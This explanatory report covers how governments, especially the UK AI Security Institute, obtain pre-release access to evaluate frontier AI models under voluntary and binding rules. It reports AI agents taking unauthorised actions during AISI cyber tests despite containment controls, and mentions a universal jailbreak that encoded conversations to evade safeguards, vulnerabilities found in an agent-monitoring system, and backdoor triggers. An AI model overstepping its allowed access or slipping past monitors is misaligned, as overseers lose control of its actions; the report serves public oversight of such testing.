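# Why AI companies take part in government evaluation of their models, under mandatory and voluntary rules

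## What taking part in an AI evaluation involves, and how governments seek it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop these models, and each company decides when to release a model and who may use it. Since 2023, several governments have wanted to test frontier models themselves. Their main worries are that a model could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a computer network, or that it could act in ways nobody intended. Because the developers hold the models, a government that wants to examine one before release has to compel the developer by law or get its agreement.

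The public bodies that do this testing date from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, when the United Kingdom and the United States each created an AI safety institute. Rishi Sunak, then the UK prime minister, argued that AI companies could not "mark their own homework". The British institute grew out of a Frontier AI Taskforce that the government had set up that April with £100 million. Japan founded an institute in February 2024, and at a second summit, in Seoul that May, governments agreed to link their institutes in a network. The British institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June.

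### What evaluators test, and what they need from the developer

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance for evaluators from the institutes' network, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes the main kinds. A capability evaluation gives the model tasks, such as graduate-level science questions, and scores the answers, often using another language model. A propensity evaluation measures how likely the model is to behave in a certain way. In red-teaming, testers attack the safeguards to find out what gets past them. A human uplift study tests whether people do a task better with the model than with, for example, an internet search.

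A low score in any of these can mislead, because the model may have the ability but not show it under default settings. Evaluators therefore spend much of their effort on what the network calls capability elicitation, which means adjusting prompts and other conditions until the model performs as well as it can.

That work depends on the developer at almost every point. Only the developer can supply a model before release or a version without safeguards. The US institute's first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, in 2024, promised it access to major new models before and after public release, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, from NIST, the standards agency that houses the institute. Repeated runs take computing power and staff time, and the usage limits on a public interface may leave an evaluator with too few runs for a statistically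 sound result. An outside evaluator also needs the company's own test results to check whether the two sets of findings agree.

Taking part also involves giving evaluators permission to publish. Developers usually engage evaluators under confidential, case-by-case contracts, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a review of practice as of December 2025. Evaluators relied on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding, which creates a conflict of interest. Some companies mentioned outside testing in the documents they published with a model without naming the testers. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, lists confirming safety claims, adding independence and supplementing the developer's expertise as uses of outside evaluation.

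### Levels of access

The most limited form of access is the public interface that customers use. It lets an evaluator find out what an ordinary user could get the model to do. However, the safeguards hide the model's full capabilities, and testing begins only after release, when the model may already be causing harm. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that most outside evaluators had only this access at the end of 2025.

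The next level is an interface without safeguards, normally provided before release. According to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, the developer can supply a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, and switch off the classifiers, separate programs that screen inputs and outputs. It may also let the evaluator read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before its answer. Failure on a task is then better evidence that the model can't do it, because refusal is a less likely cause. Evaluators can also estimate how much protection the classifiers add by running the same questions with them on and off. CAISI's agreements of May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow for models with reduced or removed safeguards, according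 to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. However, no evaluator can try every possible input. Results depend on skill in prompting, and this kind of testing has proved unreliable at finding backdoors, hidden triggers that switch a model into different behaviour.

An evaluator can learn things from internal documents and staff that prompting the model won't reveal. The documents might cover the hazardous topics in the training data, the design of the filters, or the full record of the company's own tests. With that record, an evaluator can check whether the published scores came from the model with its safeguards on, and can see what the company never tested. Access to staff and live systems also lets an evaluator examine the company itself. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier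 AI* that much of the risk now depends on how developers use their models internally, which an evaluator cannot examine by testing a model through an interface. In March 2026, one employee of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

Even an accurate test of one model can give a false picture of the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives the example of a developer that tightly controls its flagship product while running a riskier version elsewhere in the firm. Another developer might loosen a filter or connect a new tool after the evaluation ends.

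The deepest access is to the model's weights, the numbers that are set during training and determine how the model responds. With partial access, an evaluator may see the probability the model gave to each possible next word, instead of having to ask the same question many times and count the answers. Or the evaluator may fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on data the evaluator chooses, to bring out behaviour that ordinary prompts do not. Full access, known as white-box access, lets the evaluator watch and alter the model's internal activity as it runs. Researchers have used such methods on models whose weights anyone can download, and found harmful behaviour that ordinary testing missed. In January 2026, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried them on a closed model. Developers' fear of theft has some basis, since researchers have worked out details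 of a model's size and architecture from the word probabilities alone. However, the weights can stay on the developer's servers if the evaluator works on site or through a restricted interface.

Evaluators need enough time, however much access they have. The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a document that developers may sign to show how they meet their duties under the EU AI Act. It treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025, had about a week. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues judge that in three weeks or less, evaluators can find obvious weaknesses but usually cannot design new tests or repeat the ones that failed.

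### Duty and agreement

Governments seek this access in two broad ways. Under a compliance-based regime, a developer must evaluate its models, disclose information about them or give access to them, and faces a penalty if it refuses. Under a voluntary regime, it may decline without breaking any law. Many arrangements fall somewhere in between. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) compares eight jurisdictions and warns against sorting them into two camps, because each combines legal duties, voluntary practice and development policy in its own way. Four questions help place an arrangement on this range: whether there is a duty, who does the testing, what happens if the developer refuses, and what happens if the result is bad.

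The EU AI Act requires providers (its word for developers) to do adversarial testing on their models that have what it calls systemic risk. It does not require an outsider to carry out the tests, as Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. The United Kingdom has an outside tester, AISI, with its own staff and methods, but companies choose which models to submit to it.

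In the EU, a developer that refuses an evaluation can be fined. The United Kingdom has no legal penalty for refusing, and in September *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that AISI might not get the two companies' next systems. Other governments can put pressure on a company without fining it, by naming it in public or no longer buying from it. A company that expects such treatment is not entirely free to refuse.

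After a bad result, AISI can publish its findings but cannot make a developer change a model or hold it back. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can demand corrective measures. The answer to one of the four questions does not determine the answers to the others. A developer under a legal duty may examine its own model, while one that volunteers may give a government institute access to a model with every safeguard off.

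Arrangements this different need common measures if anyone is to compare their results. Five cover most of what matters:

1. Who takes part. A scheme that the developer of the most capable model ignores leaves out much of the risk.
2. Depth of access, from the public interface to the weights, together with the time that the evaluators have.
3. Timing relative to release. Testing beforehand can inform the decision to release, whereas testing afterwards can only prompt a correction. Later versions count too, since companies often update a system without giving evaluators another look.
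4. Independence and publication: who chose the evaluator, who paid, who may edit the report, and whether the public ever sees it.
5. Effect on release. A finding may delay a model, lead to stronger safeguards or change nothing. This is usually the hardest of the five to establish, because the decision takes place inside the company.

### How countries divide

Schwab and colleagues read the laws, guidance, strategies and bills of twenty jurisdictions as they stood on 30 July 2026. They left out the United States and China because they wanted to study places that host no frontier developer and have to govern models built elsewhere. They found 136 provisions on evaluation or verification, spread over sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions. Six are binding law. Ninety provide for self-assessment, and thirty allow assessment by an independent third party (some allow either). The counts show where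 provisions are numerous but don't measure how strong they are. The study's categories also come partly from the EU AI Act, which helps explain why the EU covers them best.

Apart from the EU, South Korea is the only jurisdiction in the sample with binding obligations on developers of general-purpose models. Its 2025 Framework Act and a 2026 decree set a training-compute threshold and require AI businesses, including developers, to carry out risk management and assessment. It is less clear whether this amounts to a duty to evaluate models. Schwab and colleagues count Article 30 of the Act as a binding evaluation provision that applies to developers, but they write in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes such a duty.

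Japan also passed an AI law in 2025, with no fines for private companies. Prabhakar and colleagues describe it as relying on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure. The government applies firmer pressure through its purchasing. A 2026 guideline requires only companies that sell generative AI to the Japanese state to go through testing and a verification step before release, and to repeat the verification after a major update. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey". If this one person's account is right, Japan's voluntary rules may secure more cooperation than their legal form suggests.

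Canada, like the United Kingdom, has set up a public body to test models and relies on companies to agree to testing. It founded its AI safety institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. The institute has no enforcement powers, and a Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that Canada's voluntary code carries little weight because the major frontier developers have not signed it. In April 2026 the AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that the institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was preparing a report, according to Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols*. The word "protocols" suggests written procedures more than the models themselves. That October, Canada and the United Kingdom agreed to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

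Singapore publishes testing methods and lets companies decide whether to use them. Its AI Verify framework lists specific technical attacks to test against, and a 2026 starter kit covers applications built on language models. The only firm commitment is the government's, made in its 2023 strategy, to test frontier models itself. India takes a similar approach. In Australia and the United Arab Emirates, the rules with some force come from bodies that already had authority over those they regulate. New South Wales, for example, requires its own agencies to assess whether an AI system can resist being shut down. Such rules apply mainly to organisations that use AI, and developers may never notice them. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted bills that would make evaluation mandatory, but none had passed by the end of July.

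A binding duty to admit outside evaluators is even rarer. In the EU, developers make that commitment by signing the voluntary Code of Practice, though the AI Office also has its own power to evaluate models. Illinois, which the survey doesn't cover, will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Charnock, Williams and colleagues note that the auditor will check compliance with the state's law, which is narrower than testing whatever the auditor thinks dangerous. Of the eleven surveyed jurisdictions that have a public evaluation body, only the EU has one that can act on what it finds.

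## Public pledges from 2023 to 2026: the White House, Seoul and Paris commitments

When the US government first sought outside testing of frontier models, in 2023, no law required companies to allow it, so the government asked them for public promises. The British and South Korean governments collected a second set at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and France collected a third in Paris in November 2026. All three sets mention outside testing but let each company decide how much to allow. None created a body to check whether the companies kept their promises.

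### What the companies promised

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration. The first was to test their models before release, with testing "carried out in part by independent experts", according to the official fact sheet, archived by AGORA as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The fuller text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), commits the companies to "drawing on independent domain experts" for all major releases. The risks it lists for testing include biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves. It doesn't commit them to giving the government access to any model, so a company could keep the pledge by hiring experts it chose itself.

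The pledge also covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, so it did not apply to a model that merely matched the leader. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight more companies signed that September, and that the White House changed the test to whether a model was more powerful than the company's own best. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024.

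At Bletchley in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of them had yet to give the British institute that access. The Seoul commitments, which sixteen companies signed a month later, were no firmer on this point. Under AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies would consider the results of external evaluations "as appropriate". They would also explain "how, if at all," governments and other outsiders took part in assessing risk, a promise a company could meet by reporting that none had.

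The Seoul text was stricter about dangerous models. Signatories agreed to set thresholds at which a risk became intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model "at all" if they could not keep the risk below them. Each company also agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in France in February 2025.

French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), had six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) has a later list of nine countries, now including the United Kingdom and Japan, and nine companies, no longer including Sakana AI. Google and Meta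 signed both earlier pledges but not this one. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the United States and China did not sign either, although the US Treasury secretary joined the discussions.

Developers who signed in Paris agreed to support testing by "qualified independent evaluators" where it is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already works with evaluators can read the last condition as permission to continue as before. All signatories also committed to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. How much this adds depends on each authority's powers. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch copy list verification among the urgent priorities,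 but the Canadian copy does not, and the declaration does not assign it to anyone. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacked enforcement power.

### How far companies kept the White House pledge

Wang and colleagues made the first comprehensive attempt to find out whether the White House signatories had kept their promises. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the wording of the pledge, and searched what the 16 companies had published up to the end of 2024. A company earned a point only if its own documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

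The average score was 53%. OpenAI came highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%, and Apple came lowest at 13%. The companies did worst on securing model weights, with an average of 17% and eleven companies at zero. (The paper also gives a figure of 23%, because one of its tables has Palantir on full marks where the abstract counts it as zero.)

Eight of the 16 companies earned the point for external red-teaming: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Scale AI and Stability AI. Adobe missed it because the researchers did not count its work with outside security specialists as an organised programme. They found no evidence of external red-teaming by Amazon. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every risk area in the pledge.

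Only the same two companies earned the point for sharing information with government, so the group scored 12.5%. Both earned it for their 2024 testing agreements with the US institute. The researchers required evidence that a company had shared non-public information, so selling AI to government agencies or testifying to Congress did not count.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, and a company may do more than it publishes. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and companies have good security reasons not to describe in detail how they guard model weights. Google got no point for sharing information with government, yet Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported that the company had given earlier Gemini models to the British institute for evaluation. The study did not use press reports. But it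 also gave companies that make no audio or image models full marks for watermarking such content, which raised the overall average.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places, averaging 74% against 41% for the other ten companies. This doesn't show that joining the Forum made companies behave better, because its members include the largest developers, which have the most money and staff to spend on safety work and on writing about it. Some of the other signatories hardly develop models, so parts of the pledge barely apply to them. Companies also earned points for membership itself, since the researchers accepted it as evidence on two indicators about sharing information. That could account for up to 7 of the 34 percentage points between the groups.

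The study also cannot show how much signing the pledge changed any company's practices, because it has no scores from before July 2023. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' practices already fitted the pledge better.

### Safety frameworks after Seoul

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is easier to check, because one only has to see whether the document exists. Four more companies joined the original sixteen, and twelve of the twenty had published a framework by December 2025, according to the latest count in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. A companion list, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised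 its existing governance practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also found that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework.

The deadline probably had some effect. A few developers had been publishing such policies since September 2023, well before Seoul, but more than half of the twelve announced theirs in 2025, according to the November update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). New laws were also coming by then, so the pledge may not have been the only cause.

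*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the twelve frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It found many elements missing or vague, which made it hard to predict what a company would do or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its commitments. Companies also revise their frameworks, which the Seoul text allows if they explain the changes publicly. Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026 and has since reached version 3.4, according to METR's *Published company policies*.

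### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, claiming that it beat rival models by "meaningful margins", but published nothing about safety testing at the time. On 3 April its head of product for Gemini said that the company had already run safety tests. She said Google considered the release "experimental" and would publish a model card, the document that normally reports such tests, at the full launch. Days earlier, though, Google had opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. Fortune asked whether the British or American institute had evaluated the model but got no answer.

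The model card came out on 16 April, 22 days after the release, with only a short section on safety. A longer version followed on 28 April. It reported "significant" though not yet dangerous gains in areas including hacking, and it mentioned outside testers without naming them.

In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the activist group PauseAI, that called the delay "a troubling breach of trust". They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name the outside testers and give the dates of their work (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google DeepMind replied that it was "fulfilling our public commitments" and that its models went through rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". It then told TIME that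 the outside testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It also said AISI had received the model only after its release.

PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* accuses Google of breaking the spirit of its promise to assess risks before deployment, and of explicitly breaking its promise to explain the role of outsiders. The first charge is hard to prove, because Google said it had tested the model internally beforehand, and the Seoul text requires companies to consider external evaluations only "as appropriate". The second is stronger, because Google took five months to answer a direct question about AISI, but the promise has no deadline. It would be fair to call Google's conduct poor, but the pledge is too loose to establish a breach, and no body had the authority to rule on whether there was one.

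Other companies besides Google also published late or not at all. By the end of August, xAI had released no safety report for Grok 4, a model from July. OpenAI took 22 days to publish one for its Deep Research tool and published none for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". Because companies decided for themselves which models were "frontier" or "experimental", each could choose which releases its promises covered.

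### The case for pledges and the case against

Pledges are quick to arrange. The first seven companies signed the White House pledge while the administration was still drafting an executive order on AI, and the pledge remained in place after a later administration repealed that order. Pledges can also cover companies in different countries more easily than a statute can. The Seoul signatories include companies from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates as well as the United States and Europe. Pledges also leave companies free to try different methods, which is useful while the science of evaluation is unsettled.

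Voluntary pledges can also prepare the way for law. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the promises as "an important bridge to government action", and the companies intended them to last until regulation on the same issues took effect. Stelling and colleagues found that new legislation increasingly builds the safety frameworks into its reporting requirements. But pledges can also delay legislation, and Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, saw the companies' voluntary testing partly as a way to do this.

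The main objection to these pledges is that they bind only companies that were already willing to comply. The higher scores of the early White House signatories fit that view. So does the absence of Google and Meta from the Paris list, since a company can decline to sign a pledge it dislikes. Signing is also easy. Mistral AI, for example, signed the Paris Call after appearing on METR's list of Seoul signatories without a framework.

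The objection is slightly overstated, because the Seoul deadline seems to have led companies without frameworks to publish them. Companies had promised a specific document by a specific date, so outsiders could see who missed the deadline. The pledges on outside testing included neither, and the Paris Call, two and a half years after Seoul, sets no date by which a developer must give an independent evaluator access.

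## The UK AI Security Institute: access by agreement

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more than 30 models, although British law has never required a developer to hand one over. AISI is part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which took it over in July 2026 when the government closed the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has no statute of its own. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) noted that, unlike the EU's AI Office, AISI neither monitors compliance with rules nor investigates possible breaches.

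### What AISI offers developers

A company that gives AISI access to a model gets expert testing at public expense. The government has put £360 million into AISI, according to News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), while its American counterpart, CAISI, was due to get about $10 million in 2026. The British figure appears to be a total over several years, so the yearly gap is smaller than it looks, though still large. AISI's website lists over 100 technical staff, including senior people who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

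The money matters partly because good tests use a lot of computing power. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports that in July 2026 AISI warned that developers and policymakers who rely on cheap tests may underestimate how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, and said that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

A developer that shares an unreleased model with AISI also has to trust the institute to keep it secure. AISI has close ties to the British security services. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that it works with them on emerging threats. AISI says its advisory board in 2024 included Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and a deputy national security adviser. These ties may also give its testers knowledge of weapons and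 hacking that a company would struggle to find elsewhere.

In return, developers mainly get a list of weaknesses. AISI's specialists in adversarial machine learning, the study of how to deliberately make AI systems fail, look for ways round a company's safeguards. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes this work as a way to inform governments about the risks and to help developers secure their systems. AISI also gives away its testing software, Inspect, which several other national institutes and independent evaluators now use.

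By February 2026 AISI had access agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Google DeepMind had also given it Gemini 3 before release.

### From access to publication

AISI's 2025 work with Anthropic and OpenAI, in which CAISI also took part, is the best-documented example of how a test proceeds. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the two companies began by handing over models, documentation, non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

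The testers then attacked the safeguards and reported what they found to the company. In its own account of the work, published that September, Anthropic said the testers had found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets many different harmful requests past the safeguards. It encoded the conversation so that Anthropic's usual detection methods missed it. Anthropic restructured its safeguards to stop similar attacks too, rather than blocking only that method.

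Anthropic chose to make that change, as AISI can only suggest fixes. Even so, fixes seem to be common. AISI's findings lead to "tangible changes to AI models before deployment", according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*. In one reported case, AISI found several serious weaknesses that could have helped someone develop biological weapons, and the developer fixed them before launch. Nearly all the evidence for these fixes comes from AISI, ministers and the companies, who all benefit if the arrangement looks successful. Anthropic's account is more convincing than most because the company had to admit that its safeguards had failed.

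Publication came last, and in this case the companies did most of it. Anthropic and OpenAI each published an account of the work, and AISI published a short post welcoming both. In general, AISI and its ministers decide what AISI publishes, and each developer decides what to say about the tests in its own documents. It is unclear how far a developer can stop AISI from publishing a finding.

Ministers do not routinely reveal which models AISI is testing. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI their latest models before release, as Google DeepMind had done with Gemini 3. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on models being tested (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In 2024 a committee of MPs had called on AISI to name the models it had tested before release, summarise the results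 and state whether it had asked for changes, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*.

Parliament has also had trouble meeting with AISI. In September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that its request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. Secrecy about an unreleased product is easy to defend, but it is harder to justify not telling the public, once a model is released, whether AISI had tested it.

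### The access record from 2023 to 2026

Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI were among the companies that agreed at Bletchley in November 2023 to work with governments on safety testing. The following April, Politico reported that three of those four had not yet given the AI Security Institute (AISI) a model before release. Computer Weekly reported that the Commons science committee raised the matter before that year's general election. AISI gave a more positive account in 2024, saying it had published results for four language models and carried out "several pre-deployment tests". Politico's report and AISI's account could both be true, since one developer could have supplied several models.

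Access then improved. In late 2024, AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Thurnherr and colleagues put AISI's total at 16 models by March 2025. The latest published figure is over 30, from the ministerial answer that mentions "tangible changes."

That total doesn't show how long AISI had with each model, how much it could see, or how many of the tests took place before release. AISI received Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, only after its public release.

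The ministerial answer names OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies whose models AISI has tested. It is less clear which companies' models it has not tested. In May 2026 a minister told the Commons that AISI was one of the only labs in the world that had "engaged with all the frontier companies" before they released models, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. But "engaged with" does not necessarily mean tested, and four months earlier the government had declined to confirm access to models from xAI or Meta. Chinese developers are another likely gap. Many of them publish their models' weights, so AISI can download and test those models, but only after they are released to the public.

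The US government caused the most serious interruption, in September 2026. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). An American official said that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". That claim is hard to reconcile with the earlier tests in Britain.

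Anthropic had already kept one model, Mythos 5.1, from AISI that month. On 22 September it launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly listed these among the models the request affected. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to be complying. OpenAI declined to comment, so it is uncertain whether the company held anything back.

The White House reversed its position within weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give AISI early access (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). The next day the British government announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, after work with developers and the US government (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh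 and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. Companies had launched three models just before the interruption became public. Any that AISI had not yet seen were already on the market when access returned, so testing could no longer inform their release.

### Findings that developers may not have welcomed

AISI has published several results that reflect poorly on the industry, even though it depends on companies' goodwill and so has a reason to avoid embarrassing them.

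In August 2026, AISI reported that AI agents running on companies' models had taken unauthorised actions during its own cybersecurity tests. It had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' classifiers for hacking requests because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* points out that these conditions limit how far the result applies to ordinary customers. But developers also run their own models with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI and Anthropic reported similar incidents that summer.

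The finding was at least as awkward for AISI, whose controls had failed to contain the agents. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament that existing security measures and thorough monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented all of the summer's incidents, which included AISI's. AISI stopped the relevant work, investigated and published the results. It is now restricting internet access more tightly, monitoring tests as they run and strengthening its sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain a model. Companies have good reason to check the progress of that work before lending AISI an unreleased model with its safeguards off.

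Other publications have been uncomfortable for the industry as a whole. Tests that AISI published in May 2026, which Narayan cited in the September statement, showed that the longest cyber task frontier models could reliably finish had doubled in length every five months since late 2024. The newest models were well ahead of that trend. A study AISI published in December 2025 found that training language models to be politically persuasive made them up to 51% more persuasive but also less accurate.

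Companies kept working with AISI after all of these. The interruption in September 2026 came only a few weeks after the August report, but the White House gave a reason unrelated to what AISI had published.

### Whether AISI should have legal powers

The Labour government that took office in July 2024 promised to legislate. In its reply to the Commons science committee, it agreed that AI needed its own law and said it would soon consult on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. It also planned to put AISI on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. The stated aim was to strengthen AISI's voluntary work with developers. Such a law could protect AISI from closure by a future government but still leave companies free to refuse it access.

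No such law had appeared by the autumn of 2026, when the summer's incidents raised the question again. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, asked whether the government still thought voluntary commitments were enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). In a letter to another committee later that month, the minister, Narayan (2026), kept the "full range of potential interventions" open. By 12 October the minister was promising to "legislate wherever necessary" (Narayan, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, 2026).

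A week later the government tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the government presented it as a way to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and stop them recurring, with secondary legislation and a consultation with industry to follow. Smith (2026) read the clause much more broadly in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion piece opposing it. On that reading, ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to test their models and penalise those that refused. A developer would be covered by the Bill if, for example, an energy company used its model. The power's strength in practice would depend largely on the secondary legislation. The power would belong to the government, which could assign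 it to a body other than AISI.

In mid-November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) still listed the lack of statutory powers to access models among ten gaps in British AI policy.

One argument against compulsion is that companies might share less than they now do by choice. A law has to specify what a developer must provide, and a company that resents the law may provide nothing more. Non-public tools, early prototypes and frank conversations about known weaknesses are difficult to write into a statute. An engineer may also speak less freely to someone who could use the answer in an enforcement case. This argument is plausible, but Britain has no direct evidence for it because AISI has never had powers of compulsion.

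In evidence to Parliament, a minister made a different argument, about speed. The minister said the government had first built up public-sector expertise, "not least through the AI Security Institute", so that it could regulate quickly when things went wrong, and doubted that "static forms of regulation" would suit a technology that changes so fast.

Smith worries more about losing access to the models themselves. Britain has no developer of leading general-purpose models, so it depends on American and Chinese models, which companies might release there late or not at all. Smith cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. But these figures are weak evidence against a law requiring tests, because Britain had no such law and something else must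 have caused its delays.

Supporters of compulsory access reply that companies can withdraw voluntary access when it matters most, because a company has most reason to refuse a test when it is in a hurry to release a model or suspects that the results will be bad. The business committee's report adds that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents, or act when AISI's assessment of a model differs from their own. In July 2026 a research group called for a new regulator that could compel access, set conditions for release and step in when it found harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group*.

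The events of September 2026 seem to support the case for a legal duty on developers, since AISI lost access just as several major models came out. But the White House interrupted that access, and the companies may have been willing to continue. A British legal duty could have given them grounds to refuse the White House, but it could also have left them facing conflicting demands from two governments. The US government had more power over them, and earlier that year it had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. Legal powers over developers would probably help AISI more when a company is reluctant than when a US administration is determined to prevent access.

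Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest making AISI less dependent on early access by having it help British testing firms grow and do more research on ways to verify what developers claim about their systems. This work would keep AISI useful if access failed again, but it would not replace the tests AISI could no longer do.

### Staff who leave for the companies

Legal powers would not help AISI keep its staff. It has recruited well despite paying less than the private sector, but the companies it tests want the same people. Chris Canal runs EquiStamp, an evaluation firm that has worked with the British government. He told Axios for *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom* that, several times, someone on the government side had suddenly given two weeks' notice or less and then turned up in "a great position at OpenAI". This is one person's account, and it is unclear from it how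 many of those people worked at AISI.

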